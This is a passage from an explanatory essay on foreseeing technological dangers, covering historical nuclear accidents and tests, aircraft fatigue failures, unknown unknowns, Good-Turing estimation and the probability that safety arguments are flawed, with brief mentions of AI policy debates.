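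With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way to prompt criticality. The formula gives a period of 0.085/0.0006, or about 140 seconds, and Fermi reports about two minutes. When a control rod was within a centimeter of its critical position, the period was about four hours. Adjusting the power by hand was so easy that the team hardly used its automatic regulator. Even without delayed neutrons, the period would have been 1.7 seconds, and the power would only have roughly tripled while the safety rods went in.

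The first reactor is probably the best example in the historical record of people understanding a dangerous invention and preventing the harm beforehand. The scientists had a theory, tested it on something that couldn't hurt them, checked it every day as they got closer, and kept the final step very small. Not everybody would call the experiment prudent, though. The Atomic Heritage Foundation writes that the scientists could not be sure of controlling the reaction, and that Fermi, asked what he would do if anything went wrong, replied, "I will walk away – leisurely". The reactor had no shielding or cooling, and the university stood in the middle of Chicago.

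### Two deaths at Los Alamos

A chain reaction killed the physicist Louis Slotin less than four years after he helped build the monitoring and control equipment for the Chicago pile.

Physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, wanted to know how close a ball of plutonium came to criticality when surrounded by materials that reflected escaping neutrons back into it. They often tested this by placing the materials by hand. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core when his counters showed that the next brick would make it supercritical. As he pulled the brick away, it slipped and fell onto the stack. He knocked it off, but he had already received a fatal dose of radiation and died less than a month later.

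On May 21, 1946, Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. He was lowering a hollow half-shell of beryllium over it, and only the blade of a screwdriver kept the shell from closing completely. The screwdriver slipped. Slotin flipped the shell onto the floor within about a second, and died nine days later.

Both men understood the mechanism. They knew roughly where the threshold was from calculations and earlier experiments, and their counters measured the distance to it. They lacked the fourth condition, a safeguard faster than the process. Plutonium metal contains no moderator, so each neutron generation lasts only around a hundred-millionth of a second. The delayed share of plutonium's neutrons is also only about a third of uranium-235's, which makes the band between critical and prompt critical much narrower. If k is 0.001 past prompt criticality, the period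 is about ten millionths of a second, while a person needs about a fifth of a second to react.

Gravity also made Slotin's experiment more dangerous. In Chicago, if someone let go of a safety rod, a weight pulled it into the pile and stopped the reaction, whereas letting go in Slotin's experiment closed the shell and started one. After his death, Los Alamos stopped doing such experiments by hand and moved the operators to a control room about a quarter of a mile away. This simple change needed no new physics, and the laboratory could have made it after the first death.

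Experiments of this sort bring people close to the threshold on purpose. Of the American cases in the list *Criticality Accidents*, fourteen happened during experiments, six in production or processing, and five in reactor work. Such accidents later became rare. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last one in the United States to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999. It credits safety standards, sturdier designs and laboratories sharing lessons with each other, among other things.

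The 1999 accident happened at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. Workers poured batches of uranium solution into a wide tank instead of the narrow columns that the plant's license required. In a narrow column, so many neutrons escape that k stays below 1. The seventh batch made the tank critical, and two of the workers died. The license had described such an accident as not credible, and the plant had no proper alarm for one. Physicists had understood this danger for more than half a century, but the workers had never learned why the shape of the tank mattered.

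### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986, was an RBMK, a Soviet design with a graphite moderator and water cooling. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines the design alongside a Soviet commission's report.

Two features of the design mattered most. The first was the *void effect*. In an RBMK, graphite is the moderator, so the cooling water affects the chain reaction mainly by absorbing neutrons. When the water boils, the steam bubbles ("voids") absorb fewer neutrons than liquid water, so k rises, which produces more heat and more steam. In a reactor where the water is also the moderator, boiling usually slows the reaction.

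The designers had calculated that if all the water turned to steam, k would rise at first and then fall, and the reactor would shut itself down. Later calculations showed k rising by about five times the delayed-neutron fraction, and a rise of one such fraction is enough for prompt criticality. The Soviet commission traced the large void effect to a wish to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel. It also found no calculations or measurements of the effect below half power.

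The other feature was the design of the control rods. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod to keep water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod. When a rod was all the way up, 1.25 meters of water remained below the graphite. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the rod came down and pushed this water out, k rose in the bottom of the core before the absorbing part arrived. An emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the chain reaction for the first few seconds. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

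The accident began with a safety test. The plant's engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut off could power the cooling pumps for a while. The times below come from the Soviet commission's chronology, which the IAEA printed with its own report.

- *April 25, 1:06 a.m.* The operators began to lower the power. In the afternoon the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked for a delay, so the reactor stayed at half power until 11:10 p.m.
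- *April 26, 12:28 a.m.* While the operators were switching between control systems, the power dropped to almost nothing, for reasons that remain unclear. Meanwhile xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and had stopped the first large reactor at Hanford in 1944, was building up in the core.
- *1:03 a.m.* The operators had got the power back to 200 megawatts by pulling out nearly all the rods. The test plan called for 700, but they went ahead. The cooling water was close to boiling as it entered the core.
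- *1:23:04 a.m.* They shut off the steam to the turbine. Four of the eight main pumps began to slow down, and less water flowed through the core.
- *1:23:40 a.m.* An operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the rods started to move in.
- *1:23:43 a.m.* Alarms signaled that the power was rising too fast. The log for about 1:24 records severe shocks and says that the rods stopped before they reached the bottom.

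The reactor's 2,000-tonne cover could withstand the steam from two burst fuel channels. Many more burst, and the pressure lifted the cover and tore the remaining channels apart.

Physicists still disagree about what started the surge. Nuclear Engineering International describes one view that the slowing pumps started it by letting the water boil from the bottom of the core upwards, and another that the control rods did. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test, rejected the pump explanation in an article in the same magazine, arguing that the flow had fallen by only 10% in 36 seconds and that the automatic regulator had coped. The IAEA thinks the rods were probably decisive, but says the cause hardly matters, since several weaknesses of this reactor could each have led to much the same accident.

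Three of the four conditions failed outright. The calculation of what steam would do was wrong, and nobody had made one for low power. The operators also couldn't properly measure how close they were to danger. This depended on the operating margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorber still in the core. The rules required a margin of at least 15, but the computer that calculated it was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each result. A calculation after the accident put the margin at 8 just before the test began. The safeguard, the shutdown system, was slower than the chain reaction and at first had the opposite of its intended effect. Soviet research after the accident found that with a margin of 7 rods, the system raised k for the first eight seconds.

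The failure of the remaining condition, understanding the mechanism, is less obvious because some people did understand the important parts. Engineers discovered the control-rod effect in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, and the Soviet commission says tests on the Chernobyl reactor itself revealed it at about the same time. The chief designer wrote to the other plants and promised changes, but never made them. According to the IAEA, many people apparently believed the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

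This was *unheeded knowledge*, a danger that someone understood but that those in charge did not know about or did not act on. The operators did not know that shutting down the reactor could increase its power. They thought the minimum of 15 rods was meant to help them keep the power even across the core, and nobody had told them that a low margin also strengthened the void effect. They also had not learned the real causes of a 1975 accident at an RBMK near Leningrad. After that accident, the Kurchatov Institute, the scientific manager of the RBMK project, had called for an additional, faster shutdown system.

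In August 1986, Soviet officials presented an account in Vienna that blamed the operators, and the IAEA's first report largely accepted it. Another article in Nuclear Engineering International recounts that Western nuclear experts, who had to reassure their own anxious public, also endorsed the Soviet account's main points. In 1992 the IAEA shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the Soviet system of regulation. Some of the supposed violations had not been violations. For example, no rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, though the agency thought there should have been one.

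It still criticized the operators for changing the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power, and for leaving the rods where even well-designed ones would have been slow to take effect. Both criticisms seem fair, but a crew that doesn't know when the reactor becomes dangerous can't judge how much risk it is taking.

The Soviet authorities announced the main improvements to the RBMK less than a month and a half after the explosion. The improvements included keeping more absorber in the core and reducing how far the rods could be withdrawn. Later the plants installed a shutdown system that could insert its rods in 2.5 seconds. The Soviet commission took the speed of the announcement as a sign that the designers had known all along how to make the reactor safer.

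## Unknown unknowns, the dangers on nobody's list

People can estimate how close they are to a danger only if they have thought of it. At the Moerdijk chemical plant, nobody's estimates included the reaction that caused the explosion.

This was an *unknown unknown*, a danger that decision-makers have not thought of and so leave out of their estimates. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, made the phrase famous at a 2002 press briefing, though engineers had used it long before. A *known unknown* is a danger people have thought of but whose size or likelihood they cannot state.

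When engineers add up the chance of an accident, they can include a pessimistic guess for a danger they know about but can't measure, but they leave out a danger nobody has thought of, which amounts to counting its probability as zero however likely it is.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in 1921. He used *risk* for cases where people can measure the probabilities, as in roulette, and *uncertainty* for cases where they can't, as when a company launches a product unlike any before it. The company can still say what might happen, so Knight's uncertainty is close to a known unknown.

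Andrew Stirling, who studies science policy, also asks whether people know what the possible outcomes are. Combining the two questions gives a four-way table, filled in here with invented examples about a pressure cooker:

| | The possible outcomes are clear | The possible outcomes are in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **The probabilities are clear** | *Risk*: one valve in 10,000 sticks | *Ambiguity*: steam will certainly peel the paint, but people disagree on whether that counts as harm |
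| **The probabilities are in doubt** | *Uncertainty*: a new alloy might corrode, but nobody knows how often | *Ignorance*: nobody has thought of a bean skin blocking the vent |

Unknown unknowns belong under ignorance. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling complains that expert advisers tend to treat all four situations as risk. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave a tiny range of error or none, yet their results differed by several orders of magnitude, enough to justify almost any ranking of the technologies. This disagreement is good evidence that experts overstate their precision, but comparing studies can't reveal a harm that all of them left out. Stirling's example of ignorance is a group of chemicals that seemed harmless until scientists found they were damaging the ozone layer.

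Brian Wynne (2019), in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP* (the precautionary principle), describes ignorance as not even knowing the right questions to ask. He distinguishes this from *indeterminacy*, where a situation is too complex and open-ended to predict, and people forget the limited conditions under which they learned what they know. For example, a manufacturer might test its pressure cookers thoroughly with water, but some cooks might use them to fry chicken in oil. More tests with water would not help, because the outcome depends on what the cooks decide to do.

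With unheeded knowledge, by contrast, somebody does understand the danger, but to the people it harms it may look the same as an unknown unknown. In 1986 the operators at Chernobyl didn't know about the control-rod effect, but the chief designer did. Any claim that a danger was unknown therefore has to specify who didn't know about it and when.

Whether a danger was known also depends on how precisely people described it. A warning that something might break applies to most accidents but is too vague to help prevent them. It makes more sense to count a danger as known once somebody has described it well enough to look for it or guard against it.

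### When accepted knowledge is wrong

In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found that warnings had preceded all of them. Better organizations could in principle prevent disasters like these by acting on the warnings. But John Downer argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that they can't prevent every disaster, because some happen when a technical assumption that engineers had good reason to believe turns out to be wrong. He calls these *epistemic accidents*.

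His main example is a Boeing 737 that was flying between two Hawaiian islands on April 28, 1988, when an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the aircraft's metal skin into small panels, with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading, and had allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. It had also pressurized and depressurized a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number it planned for the aircraft's working life, without producing a major crack.

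The section in the test was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The aircraft over Hawaii was 19 years old and had spent years in salty air, and the glue between its metal sheets had partly failed. Salt water got into the gaps and corroded the sheets, and the corrosion strained the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at neighboring rivet holes, then suddenly joined into one crack too long for the straps to stop.

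No test can reproduce every condition that might matter, so engineers choose which ones to include based on what they already believe. Downer's *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019) gives the example of a bacterium that a German company had modified to turn crop waste into alcohol. The early safety tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon added the bacterium to living soil, the wheat growing in it died within two weeks. Scientists disagreed about how much damage it could have done outdoors, but tests in sterile soil could not have revealed the problem.

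Epistemic accidents differ from what the sociologist Charles Perrow called *normal accidents*, in which small, ordinary faults combine in an unlikely way. In the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, valves stuck, one indicator light was wrong and a tag covered another. That exact combination will probably never happen again, and engineers learned little from it about valves or lights. An epistemic accident is likely to happen again until somebody corrects the mistaken belief behind it, and engineers can learn a lot from it. Downer expects more of these accidents in highly innovative technologies, where engineers have less experience.

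Downer also argues that epistemic accidents must exist, because some accidents come from false beliefs and even the best-supported beliefs are uncertain. But this shows only that they are possible, since all the false beliefs behind actual accidents might have been careless. Even the Hawaiian case isn't clear-cut, because the industry already knew that flaws in some early 737s caused cracks, and the official investigators criticized the airline's maintenance. Downer accepts that people can dispute any example and that companies might use the idea to escape blame. Still, it seems very unlikely that every mistaken belief in the history of engineering was somebody's fault.

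### The Comet, 1954

In 1954, metal fatigue destroyed two de Havilland Comets, the world's first jet airliners. On January 10, one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers modified every part they suspected, then resumed flights in March. On April 8, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

A pressurized cabin swells slightly on every flight. Metal that is stretched repeatedly can crack under a load much smaller than the one needed to break it in a single pull, which is called *fatigue*. De Havilland knew about fatigue, and by 1953 it had put a section of cabin through about 18,000 simulated flights before a crack started at the corner of a window. The Comet lost near Elba had made only about 1,290 pressurized flights, and the one lost near Naples about 900.

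The fatigue test was misleading because de Havilland's engineers had earlier checked the strength of the same cabin section by pumping it up to as much as twice its working pressure. This permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the windows, where the stress was greatest. When the pressure dropped, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched parts. That squeeze canceled some of the pull on them during every simulated flight, so the section lasted far longer than an ordinary cabin would.

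Investigators at Farnborough in England then put a Comet that had been in service into a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including those the plane had actually flown. Downer blames the Comet's square windows, which concentrated stress at their corners. The Elba wreckage showed the same fault at an opening in the roof for a radio aerial.

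Metal fatigue was a known danger in 1954. Engineers had studied it for more than a century, and in 1948 Nevil Shute, a novelist and aircraft engineer, had published *No Highway*, about an airliner whose tail is going to fall off because of it. De Havilland would have found the problem if it had run its fatigue test on a section it hadn't first overinflated. The excess pressure had made the section stronger, an effect gunmakers used on purpose to strengthen barrels. The unknown unknown was this flaw in the test, which led the company to rule out a real danger.

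### Castle Bravo, 1954

Between the two Comet crashes, on March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the Pacific. The test was called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, and thought anything from 4 to 8 possible. They got 15. (Accounts of the prediction vary: Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, gives 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6.)

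The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a lot of energy. The usual explanation is that the designers assumed lithium-7 would do nothing, but the bomb's fast neutrons turned it into tritium as well. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) uses this story in an argument about superintelligent AI, as a case where outstanding scientists missed "a deadly possibility latent in nature".

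Bates and Chadwick (2024), both of Los Alamos, say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the story is false. They agree that scientists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test put the likelihood of one tritium-producing reaction at about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos had worked out a nearly correct figure, mostly from existing measurements. But when Bates and Chadwick recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to its power. Scientists at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with their own codes.

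Outsiders can't repeat the calculation without the bomb's secret design, but the agreement between two laboratories is strong evidence. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw, perhaps in how the original calculations modeled materials under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be known. Nielsen's general point about hidden dangers may still be right, but the lithium story no longer supports it.

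The designers gave a range for the bomb's power, so they knew it was uncertain, but the range was much too narrow. Whatever they left out was an unknown unknown in 1954 and is a known unknown today, because physicists know that something was missing but can't say what.

Most of the harm came from *fallout*, radioactive debris that drops back to the ground, and the planners made a separate mistake about it. They had taken more care before earlier tests, when they knew less. Before the first tests at Bikini, in 1946, the military moved the people of three other atolls because it did not know how far the contamination would spread. In 1952, before the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, called Mike, it put the people of the nearest inhabited atoll on a ship. Scientists also met beforehand to discuss whether the explosion might start an underwater landslide and a tsunami, and others studied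 whether the dust might cool the planet.

*Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that the Mike test produced a great deal of fallout, but it blew out over the open sea, while the monitoring seems to have been only on islands. The test therefore seemed to have produced surprisingly little fallout. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, describes how planners concluded that they could run the next tests without evacuating nearby atolls, which also suited a reduced budget.

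The planners expected Bravo's debris to rise into the stratosphere and spread out. According to Popular Mechanics' *How a U.S. Bomb Test Became a Nuclear Disaster* (2026), officials thought fallout would take 12 to 15 hours to reach inhabited atolls. Instead, the explosion broke the coral reef into sand-sized grains, which fell quickly. A white powder began to land on Rongelap Atoll after about five hours. As a rule of thumb, the radiation from fallout drops tenfold each time its age increases sevenfold, so the powder would have been roughly a third as radioactive if it had taken 12 to 15 hours to arrive.

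About 665 islanders received too much radiation. Children on Rongelap played in the powder, and the island was evacuated two days after the explosion. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for as much as 55% of all cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae. The powder also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, one of whom died.

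The planners had twice before moved people out of the way of fallout, so they could clearly have imagined the danger. Measuring Mike's fallout at sea would probably have shown how much there was. Wellerstein judges the radiological disaster "utterly avoidable", even allowing for the uncertainty about the bomb's power and the weather, and the earlier evacuations support his judgment. Fallout was a known danger that the task force badly underestimated, but it was an unknown unknown for many of the islanders, who knew nothing about it or the test before the powder landed on them.

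### The Hanford reactor, 1944

The engineers at the chemical company DuPont who built the B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, were better prepared for a surprise. The B Reactor was the first full-size reactor for making plutonium. Its uranium fuel sat in aluminum tubes that ran through a huge block of graphite, and water flowed through the tubes to carry away the heat. The water and aluminum absorbed neutrons, so the multiplication factor, k, could rise only about 2% above the level needed to keep the reaction going. Any unplanned loss of neutrons had to come out of that reserve.

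In September 1944 the operators started the reactor, and within hours its power began to fall for no apparent reason. The chain reaction stopped within a day, but it could start again some hours later.

The physicist John Wheeler guessed that the reactor was poisoning itself. Splitting uranium produces many other substances, and one of them might be decaying into another that absorbed neutrons. Wheeler picked three pairs of substances that seemed to fit, and three teams calculated how each pair would affect the reactor. The pair that matched was iodine-135 and xenon-135. Half of the iodine turns into xenon in about seven hours. Half of the xenon then decays in about nine hours, which explained why the reactor recovered after stopping.

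Wheeler had worried about this kind of problem beforehand, as Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist who worked with him, recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*. Physicists measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons in units called *barns*. Wheeler had calculated that the reactor could cope with any fission product below about 150,000 barns. The highest value anyone had measured was about 50,000, so the margin looked safe. Xenon-135 turned out to have a value of about 3.5 million by Babcock's figure, 70 times the previous record.

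Wheeler and Babcock had tried to check for the effect in a smaller reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The operators had not calibrated their instruments to measure the small changes that mattered, and Babcock did not press them to do so because he needed to stay on good terms with them. After the shutdown at Hanford, physicists ran another reactor near Chicago at full power for about twelve hours and saw the xenon effect. Anyone who had run that reactor for long enough before the shutdown would have found it.

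DuPont had enlarged the original design from 1,500 tubes to 2,004 before construction. Filling the extra tubes with fuel gave the reactor enough spare neutrons to overcome the xenon and eventually reach full power. Without the extra tubes, Babcock thought, the reactor would at first have made no more than about 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of the planned 250.

People disagree about who deserves credit for the extra tubes. Weinberg (2004) explains in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that the physicist Eugene Wigner designed the reactor with 1,500 tubes because uranium was scarce and he had orders to use no more than 200 tons. According to one witness, Enrico Fermi was the first to suggest 2,004. Wheeler told Weinberg that George Graves, a DuPont engineer, made the decision. Babcock recalled that he and Wheeler pressed for the change, and that he presented the case to DuPont's manufacturing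 managers with Graves present. These accounts could all be true, since Fermi may have suggested the number, Wheeler and Babcock argued for it, and Graves approved it.

Babcock's argument, as he remembered it, matters more than who had the idea. He told the managers that small changes, such as holes for instruments, larger safety rods and slightly thicker tubes, kept using up the reactor's spare neutrons, which he compared to savings that could be spent on anything. He did not tell them that a fission product might stop the reactor. The managers agreed once they learned that drilling more holes in the shield would delay the reactor by only about a week.

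Wheeler had considered that a fission product might strongly absorb neutrons, so the general danger was a known unknown. But nobody knew that xenon-135 absorbed so many, and Babcock recalled Fermi calling it almost impossible. The surprise at Hanford threatened plutonium production more than lives, but it came closer to an unknown unknown than fatigue in the Comet or fallout from Bravo did.

### What general margins can do

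The spare tubes worked because anything that absorbed too many neutrons, whether xenon or extra aluminum, used up the same reserve. A margin can protect against dangers nobody has identified if those dangers use up something engineers have kept in reserve.

The Comet had a large margin of a different kind. Its cabin could stand at least twice its working pressure, but that did not protect it from fatigue, which depends on how often the metal stretches and how much stress builds up at its weakest points. At Bikini, distance would have been a good general margin. Moving the people of Rongelap far enough away would have protected them from fallout whether the bomb was too powerful, the debris fell too soon or the wind changed.

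General safety margins cost money, and engineers can't have one for everything. The extra tubes at Hanford needed about 50 tons of uranium beyond the original limit, available only because uranium had become easier to get. A margin also helps less if people gradually use it up, which Babcock feared would happen at Hanford. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* recommends responding to ignorance as well as to risk and uncertainty. It also recommends long-term monitoring, which would have helped after Mike if the planners had looked in the right place.

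### Estimating how often surprises will come

Under some conditions, we can estimate how often dangers that nobody has thought of will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the main idea to Alan Turing, who had worked with him on breaking German codes during the Second World War.

Suppose someone has records of N events and sorts them into kinds. Let n₁ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next event will be of a completely new kind is:

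n₁/N

Suppose a railway has records of 50 accidents. Some causes, such as worn brakes, appear many times, but 12 appear only once. The estimated chance that the next accident will have a cause not in the records is 12/50, or 24%.

We can see why this works by taking one of the 50 accidents out of the records at random. The chance that its cause doesn't appear among the other 49 is 12 in 50, because 12 of the accidents had a unique cause. The next accident should be about as likely to have a new cause as the one taken out.

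The same reasoning works with probabilities. If a cause has probability p in each accident, the chance that it appears exactly once in N accidents is Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing by N gives p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, the chance that the cause is absent from the first N − 1 accidents and produces the Nth. Adding this up over all causes, including those nobody has thought of, gives the chance that the Nth accident has a cause not seen before in the record. If the record is long, the chance is nearly the same for the next accident.

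The method needs surprisingly little information, but it makes several assumptions:

- The accidents are independent, and the probabilities of the different causes stay the same.
- Investigators have identified each cause correctly.
- They have sorted the causes sensibly. If they describe every accident in enough detail, all 50 are unique and the estimate is 100%. If they put them all under "equipment failure", it is 0%.

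The first assumption fails whenever railways and airlines fix a cause of accidents. If a railway eliminated every cause it had seen so far, all its future accidents would have new causes, but there would be far fewer accidents. The estimate also doesn't measure how often accidents happen or how bad they are, so the 24% could be minor faults or collapsed bridges.

The method is almost useless for a new technology. Before the first accident, n₁ and N are both zero, so the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. After one accident it is 1/1, or 100%, whatever the technology is like. A longer record helps only if the technology stays much the same while people collect it. For example, records from 1,500-tube reactors running at low power might have contained no sign of xenon's effect at full power.

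## How far safety can be shown before first use

A new technology has no accident record, so people have to rely on calculations and tests to judge its safety before first use. Some of the physicists planning the atomic bomb faced this problem in 1942, when one of them asked whether a single explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942 a small group of theorists met at Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. They also considered a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and release still more energy.

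Teller asked what the same heat would do to air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction would spread around the world. Bethe told the story in an interview reproduced in *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculation, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and soon convinced Teller. Konopinski later did the calculation more thoroughly at Los Alamos, and in 1946 he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in report LA-602.

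The argument works like the one for an ordinary fire, which spreads only if burning material heats its surroundings faster than they lose heat. At the temperatures in question, electrons have come loose from their nuclei. The nitrogen nuclei gain energy by fusing, but they also pass energy to the electrons, which give it off as radiation whenever they swerve past a nucleus. The air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes. The physicists compared the two rates at each temperature:

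safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if the safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, is below 1. Yiu (2020) reports in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* that the factor would be about 1,000 at 11 billion kelvins, and a bomb reaches only tens of millions of kelvins. The factor falls as the air gets hotter, because faster nuclei overcome their mutual repulsion more easily, but its minimum is about 1.6, at roughly 120 billion kelvins.

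The smallest safety factor was only 1.6, but the physicists had deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most energy they thought worth considering, and that all this energy stayed where it was released. They also assumed that nuclei with enough energy fused every time they met, which gave nitrogen a target area of 2 barns. Later measurements put that area below about 1 barn, which by itself would raise the smallest safety factor above 3.

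The physicists also argued that a bomb would heat too little air to start the reaction. The fast particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 meters through air, so a smaller ball of hot air would lose them before they could heat it. Heating a ball of that radius to the dangerous temperature would take all the energy from more than a million kilograms of split uranium or plutonium, and the physicists thought at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available to do it. The first atomic bomb, which the laboratory tested on July 16, 1945, in the Trinity test, split about one kilogram. If the reaction somehow started anyway, radiation leaving a large enough ball of hot air would hit electrons on its way out and carry off even more energy, which should put the reaction out within a few hundred meters.

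The physicists still ended cautiously, allowing for a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could keep itself going. They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred meters might do worldwide damage through its shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable". Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, takes that line as a sign that the risk gave them some pause before Trinity. But they wrote it after Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when they were considering much larger hydrogen bombs, so it is poor evidence of what they feared in July 1945.

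### "Three in a million"

The well-known claim that the scientists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied in the same journal: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The government asked the head of the Livermore weapons laboratory to reassess the danger, and he agreed with Bethe.

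LA-602 compares the rate at which air gains energy with the rate at which it loses it. It gives no probability, so its arithmetic could not have produced the figure of three in a million. Bethe thought Compton had never seen the calculations and so had kept worrying. If Compton did have such a figure in mind, it can only have expressed doubt about whether the physicists were right.

Bethe said he did not think about whether the atmosphere would catch fire while watching Trinity, and agreed that he had been completely certain it would not. Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on it at the test, but Bethe says this was a joke to relieve the tension.

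The story came up again in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international way of slowing AI development. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, commented that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and went ahead with the test anyway. Zhao feared that competition with China would lead to similar recklessness. The comment is preserved in a copy of the list of signatories (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Axios repeated the comparison in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

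One online reply objected that Zhao had the history wrong, because the physicists had ruled out the feared nitrogen reaction before the test and so weren't gambling. The reply is mostly right, and Zhao's comparison also has a timing problem, since Germany, which the project had been racing, surrendered two months before Trinity. But the reply went too far in concluding that the probability of ignition was zero. Ignition was impossible if the physics was correct, but a careful outsider in 1945 could still have asked how likely the physics was to be correct.

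### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned that question into a formula. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is really the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

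The bar means "given that", so P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. The report supplies only this number. Ord and his colleagues suggest that even a solid-looking argument might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. They also suppose that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe is still unlikely, again with a probability of one in a thousand. Then:

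P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The chance is now just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Bethe's position is the special case in which P(X|A) is zero, which leaves only the second term. For example, if there was a 0.3% chance that the physicists had made a serious mistake, and a 0.1% chance that air would burn if they had, the total chance would be three in a million.

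Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. A paper can have a serious flaw without being retracted, so this suggests that one in a thousand is, if anything, an optimistic guess for the chance of a serious flaw. But biomedical papers are a doubtful guide to physics, and a calculation on which the world might depend should get more checking than most.

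An argument can fail in three places. The *theory* may be wrong. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat out of the Earth that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactivity was producing heat inside it. The *model*, which applies the theory to a particular case, may leave out something important, as when somebody predicts an asteroid's path but forgets the pull of a planet. Ord and colleagues give the Castle Bravo bomb test as their example, although the usual explanation of what its model left out is now disputed. Or the *calculation* may contain a slip. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one program produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

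If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

For example, if the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9%, the whole argument has about a 98.8% chance of being sound. Most of the remaining doubt is about the model, so checking that first would be more useful than rechecking the calculation.

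The formula has drawn several objections, and Ord and colleagues answer four:

- *Doubt could just as well lower the estimate.* In general it could, but a figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise.
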